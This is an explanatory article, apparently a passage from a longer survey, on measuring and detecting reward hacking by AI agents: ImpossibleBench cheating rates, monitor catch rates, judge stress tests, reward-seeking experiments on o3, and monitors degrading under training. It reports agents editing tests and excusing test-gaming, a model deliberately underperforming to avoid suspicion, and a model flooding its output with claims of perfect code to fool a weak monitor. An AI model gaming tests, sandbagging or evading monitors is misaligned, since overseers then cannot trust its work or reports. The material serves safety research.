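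These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but 1% of the time when instructed to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. The loosest prompt required the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible, so an agent that passed the tests was still following half of its instructions. The results under the strict prompt are better evidence of gaming.

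Letting agents stop and flag a task for human attention also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Every pass on an impossible task is a confirmed violation, so Zhong and colleagues could measure how many of them AI monitors catch. They gave transcripts of the agents' work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which caught 86–89% of the violations on contest problems. On the larger SWE-bench projects, Sonnet caught 42–50% and Opus 57–65%.

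The monitor missed some violations because the agent gave a plausible excuse. In one task, an agent was supposed to replace outdated option names in a database program, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. The agent complied with the test and justified this as "backward compatibility". The monitor accepted the excuse, although the change defeated the purpose of the task.

False alarms are harder to measure. The researchers also ran the monitors on transcripts from the original, solvable tasks, but most of the flagged transcripts they read showed real cheating, such as edited tests. The share of transcripts flagged is therefore only an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

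*EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark based on contest problems, reports better results. GPT-5, as the judge, raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and missed no known case. *EvilGenie* warns that contest problems are probably much easier to judge than large projects, which agrees with the ImpossibleBench results.

When cheating is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and that a monitor catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 30 cheating runs and about 48 honest ones. If half of all runs involve cheating, 92% of the same monitor's alarms will be correct.

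The alarm threshold also needs adjusting for each judge and kind of task. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), judges that rate suspicion from 0 to 10 tend to use different parts of the scale. A 6 from one judge may indicate as much suspicion as a 9 from another.

### Stress tests for evaluators

Researchers can also test the evaluator itself by changing an output in a known way. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes two kinds of test for AI judges. Some change an answer's layout, wording or length but not its content, and a reliable judge should give the same score. Others keep the topic and structure but reverse the content so that the answer is clearly wrong, which should change the score.

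Developers need both kinds of test. A judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 will pass every test of form, and only the reversed answers will show that it is faulty. The tests of form are needed too, because a judge that detects every reversal may still favour long answers.

Context outside an answer can also sway an AI judge. *Context Over Content* (2026) had three AI judges assess 1,520 responses, from harmless to openly harmful, and varied only a sentence in their instructions about the consequences of their verdicts. The judges were more lenient when this sentence warned that low scores would lead to the tested model being retrained or shut down. In the worst case, the share of responses that a judge marked as unsafe fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of about 30%. The judges never mentioned the warning in their written reasoning, so reading that reasoning would not have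 revealed the bias.

### Serving the grader or the user

All these tests rely on a visible difference between good and bad behaviour. But a model whose goal is to please its grader behaves exactly like one whose goal is to help the user, as long as the grader rewards helping the user. The difference would emerge only when pleasing the grader and helping the user require different behaviour, which might not happen until after release.

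*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model believes about its grader to test whether the model is seeking reward or doing what its developers want. For each saved version of o3 they tested, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the model acts only on what it believes its developers want, the grader's supposed preference shouldn't affect its behaviour.

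They put the beliefs into training documents because a model might disbelieve an odd claim in its instructions or recognise it as a test. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
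| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version therefore depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. To check whether later versions simply absorb documents better, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless coding preferences, such as the style of quotation mark, and compared pairs of authorities that didn't include a grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, sensitivity to the grader tended to rise during training, while sensitivity to the other authorities changed comparatively little.

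The method also worked on a model with a known tendency to cheat. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to exploit its rewards. These figures measure a tendency, not how reliably the method would classify an unknown model.

The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI released. Most outside evaluators also can't run the test, because training the two copies requires access to the model's weights. But unlike reading a model's reasoning, the test doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. In other tests of o3 versions, the models wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%.

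### How much several checks add

No single check catches everything, so an obvious remedy is to use several. Su gives a formula for the benefit. If K checks work independently and each catches a false claim with probability s, a false claim gets past all of them with probability

(1 − s)^K.

If three checks each catch half of all false claims, 12.5% (0.5³) get through. Su presents this as a limit on the gaming rate, assuming an agent gains nothing from a false claim that a check catches.

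The formula gives an upper limit on the share of false claims that get through, which can be much lower than the share of accepted claims that are false. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims and 900 are false. The three checks let through about 113 of the false claims along with the 100 true ones, so more than half of the accepted claims are false. Using more checks also raises the number of false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, three together will flag about 14%.

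The more serious problem is that the checks may not be independent. In the table, each check still catches half of all false claims by itself. In the middle column, the checks are independent. In the right-hand column, 30% of false claims exploit a weakness that all the checks share, and the checks are independent for the rest.

| Number of checks | False claims that get through: independent | False claims that get through: 30% shared blind spot |
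|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 32% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |

With the shared weakness, checks after the second add almost nothing. If the checks share all their blind spots, ten of them will still miss half of the false claims. The three judges in *Context Over Content* were different models, yet all became more lenient in response to the same kind of sentence. A panel of AI judges may therefore be much less useful than the formula suggests. An expert, an automatic test and a record of what happened to the user are less likely to fail together.

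Su's results offer little support for the formula. In a simulation of an agent with a full set of controls, 11.5% of claimed successes were false. Replacing its review of several measures with a single measure of success raised this only to 11.7%, while removing the checks on its claims raised it to 13.7%. Su also ran two real models on 60 short tasks, but they made almost no false claims, so there was almost nothing for additional checks to catch.

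The formula is still useful for choosing checks. Suppose one check catches half of all false claims and costs £1, and another catches 80% and costs £2. Two of the £1 checks let through 25% of false claims at best, while the £2 check lets through 20% for the same money and doesn't require the errors of two checks to be independent.

### When the detector becomes a target

The main objection to all of these methods is that Goodhart's law applies to them too. Once developers train or select models to satisfy a detector, the detector becomes another proxy.

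Better Call Reward contains a small example of detectors failing. Sahoo and Shenk designed a "Confidence Theater Score" to detect replies that merely look lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also encouraged. After training, nearly every reply scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate good replies from bad. A citation check failed because it tested only whether a case name had a plausible form, and every name it found in the trained model's replies passed. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a detector must not rely on the features that the reward encourages.

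A model may also lower its score deliberately to avoid attention. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An alarm triggered only by implausibly good results would have missed this. The contrastive test has a related weakness. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise that a choice between grader and user is a test, and side with the user for that reason.

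The usual response is to keep some detectors out of training, as a sealed audit does. But *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a blog post on experiments at Aether Research, reports that a detector can become less effective even if no one trains against it. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems that it could solve by storing the answer to a visible test, and penalised it when a chosen detector flagged its work as suspicious. The detectors were a weak AI monitor, a strong one, and two probes. The researchers ran the probes on an unmodified copy of the original model, so a probe could get worse only if the trained model's writing had changed.

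Training against a probe made the AI monitors worse at telling cheating from honest work, and training against the weak monitor made the probes worse at it. In one run against the weak monitor, the model learned to state hundreds of times that its code was perfect. This completely fooled the weak monitor. The strong monitor still flagged cheating, but it also began to flag honest code, which came with the same claims, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810.

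These results come from a few dozen runs with one model in one environment, and the error bars are wide. Some are encouraging, because the model rarely evaded the strong monitor when trained against it, and this training made most of the other detectors better at distinguishing cheating from honest work. Training against a detector is therefore not always a mistake, though it seems much riskier with a weak one.

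A detector can also remain useful after a model learns to evade it. Suppose cheating runs initially average a suspicion score of 0.9 and honest runs 0.1, and the detector flags runs that score 0.5 or higher. If training lowers the averages to 0.4 and 0.05, the detector will miss most cheating, but a new threshold of 0.2 may still separate the two. The Aether experiments suggest that this kind of evasion is more common than the detector losing its ability to distinguish cheating runs from honest ones. To find that threshold, developers need new examples of cheating confirmed by other means, such as impossible tasks.

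In these experiments, the detectors that got worse usually did so gradually, so checking them several times during a run would give an earlier warning than checking once at the end. But a held-out detector, like any held-out test, becomes less useful if developers keep acting on its results. They could use one detector to decide when to intervene and save another for the final evaluation. That evaluation would be more trustworthy if they had first tested, on a model they knew to be cheating, whether training against the first detector makes the second less accurate.
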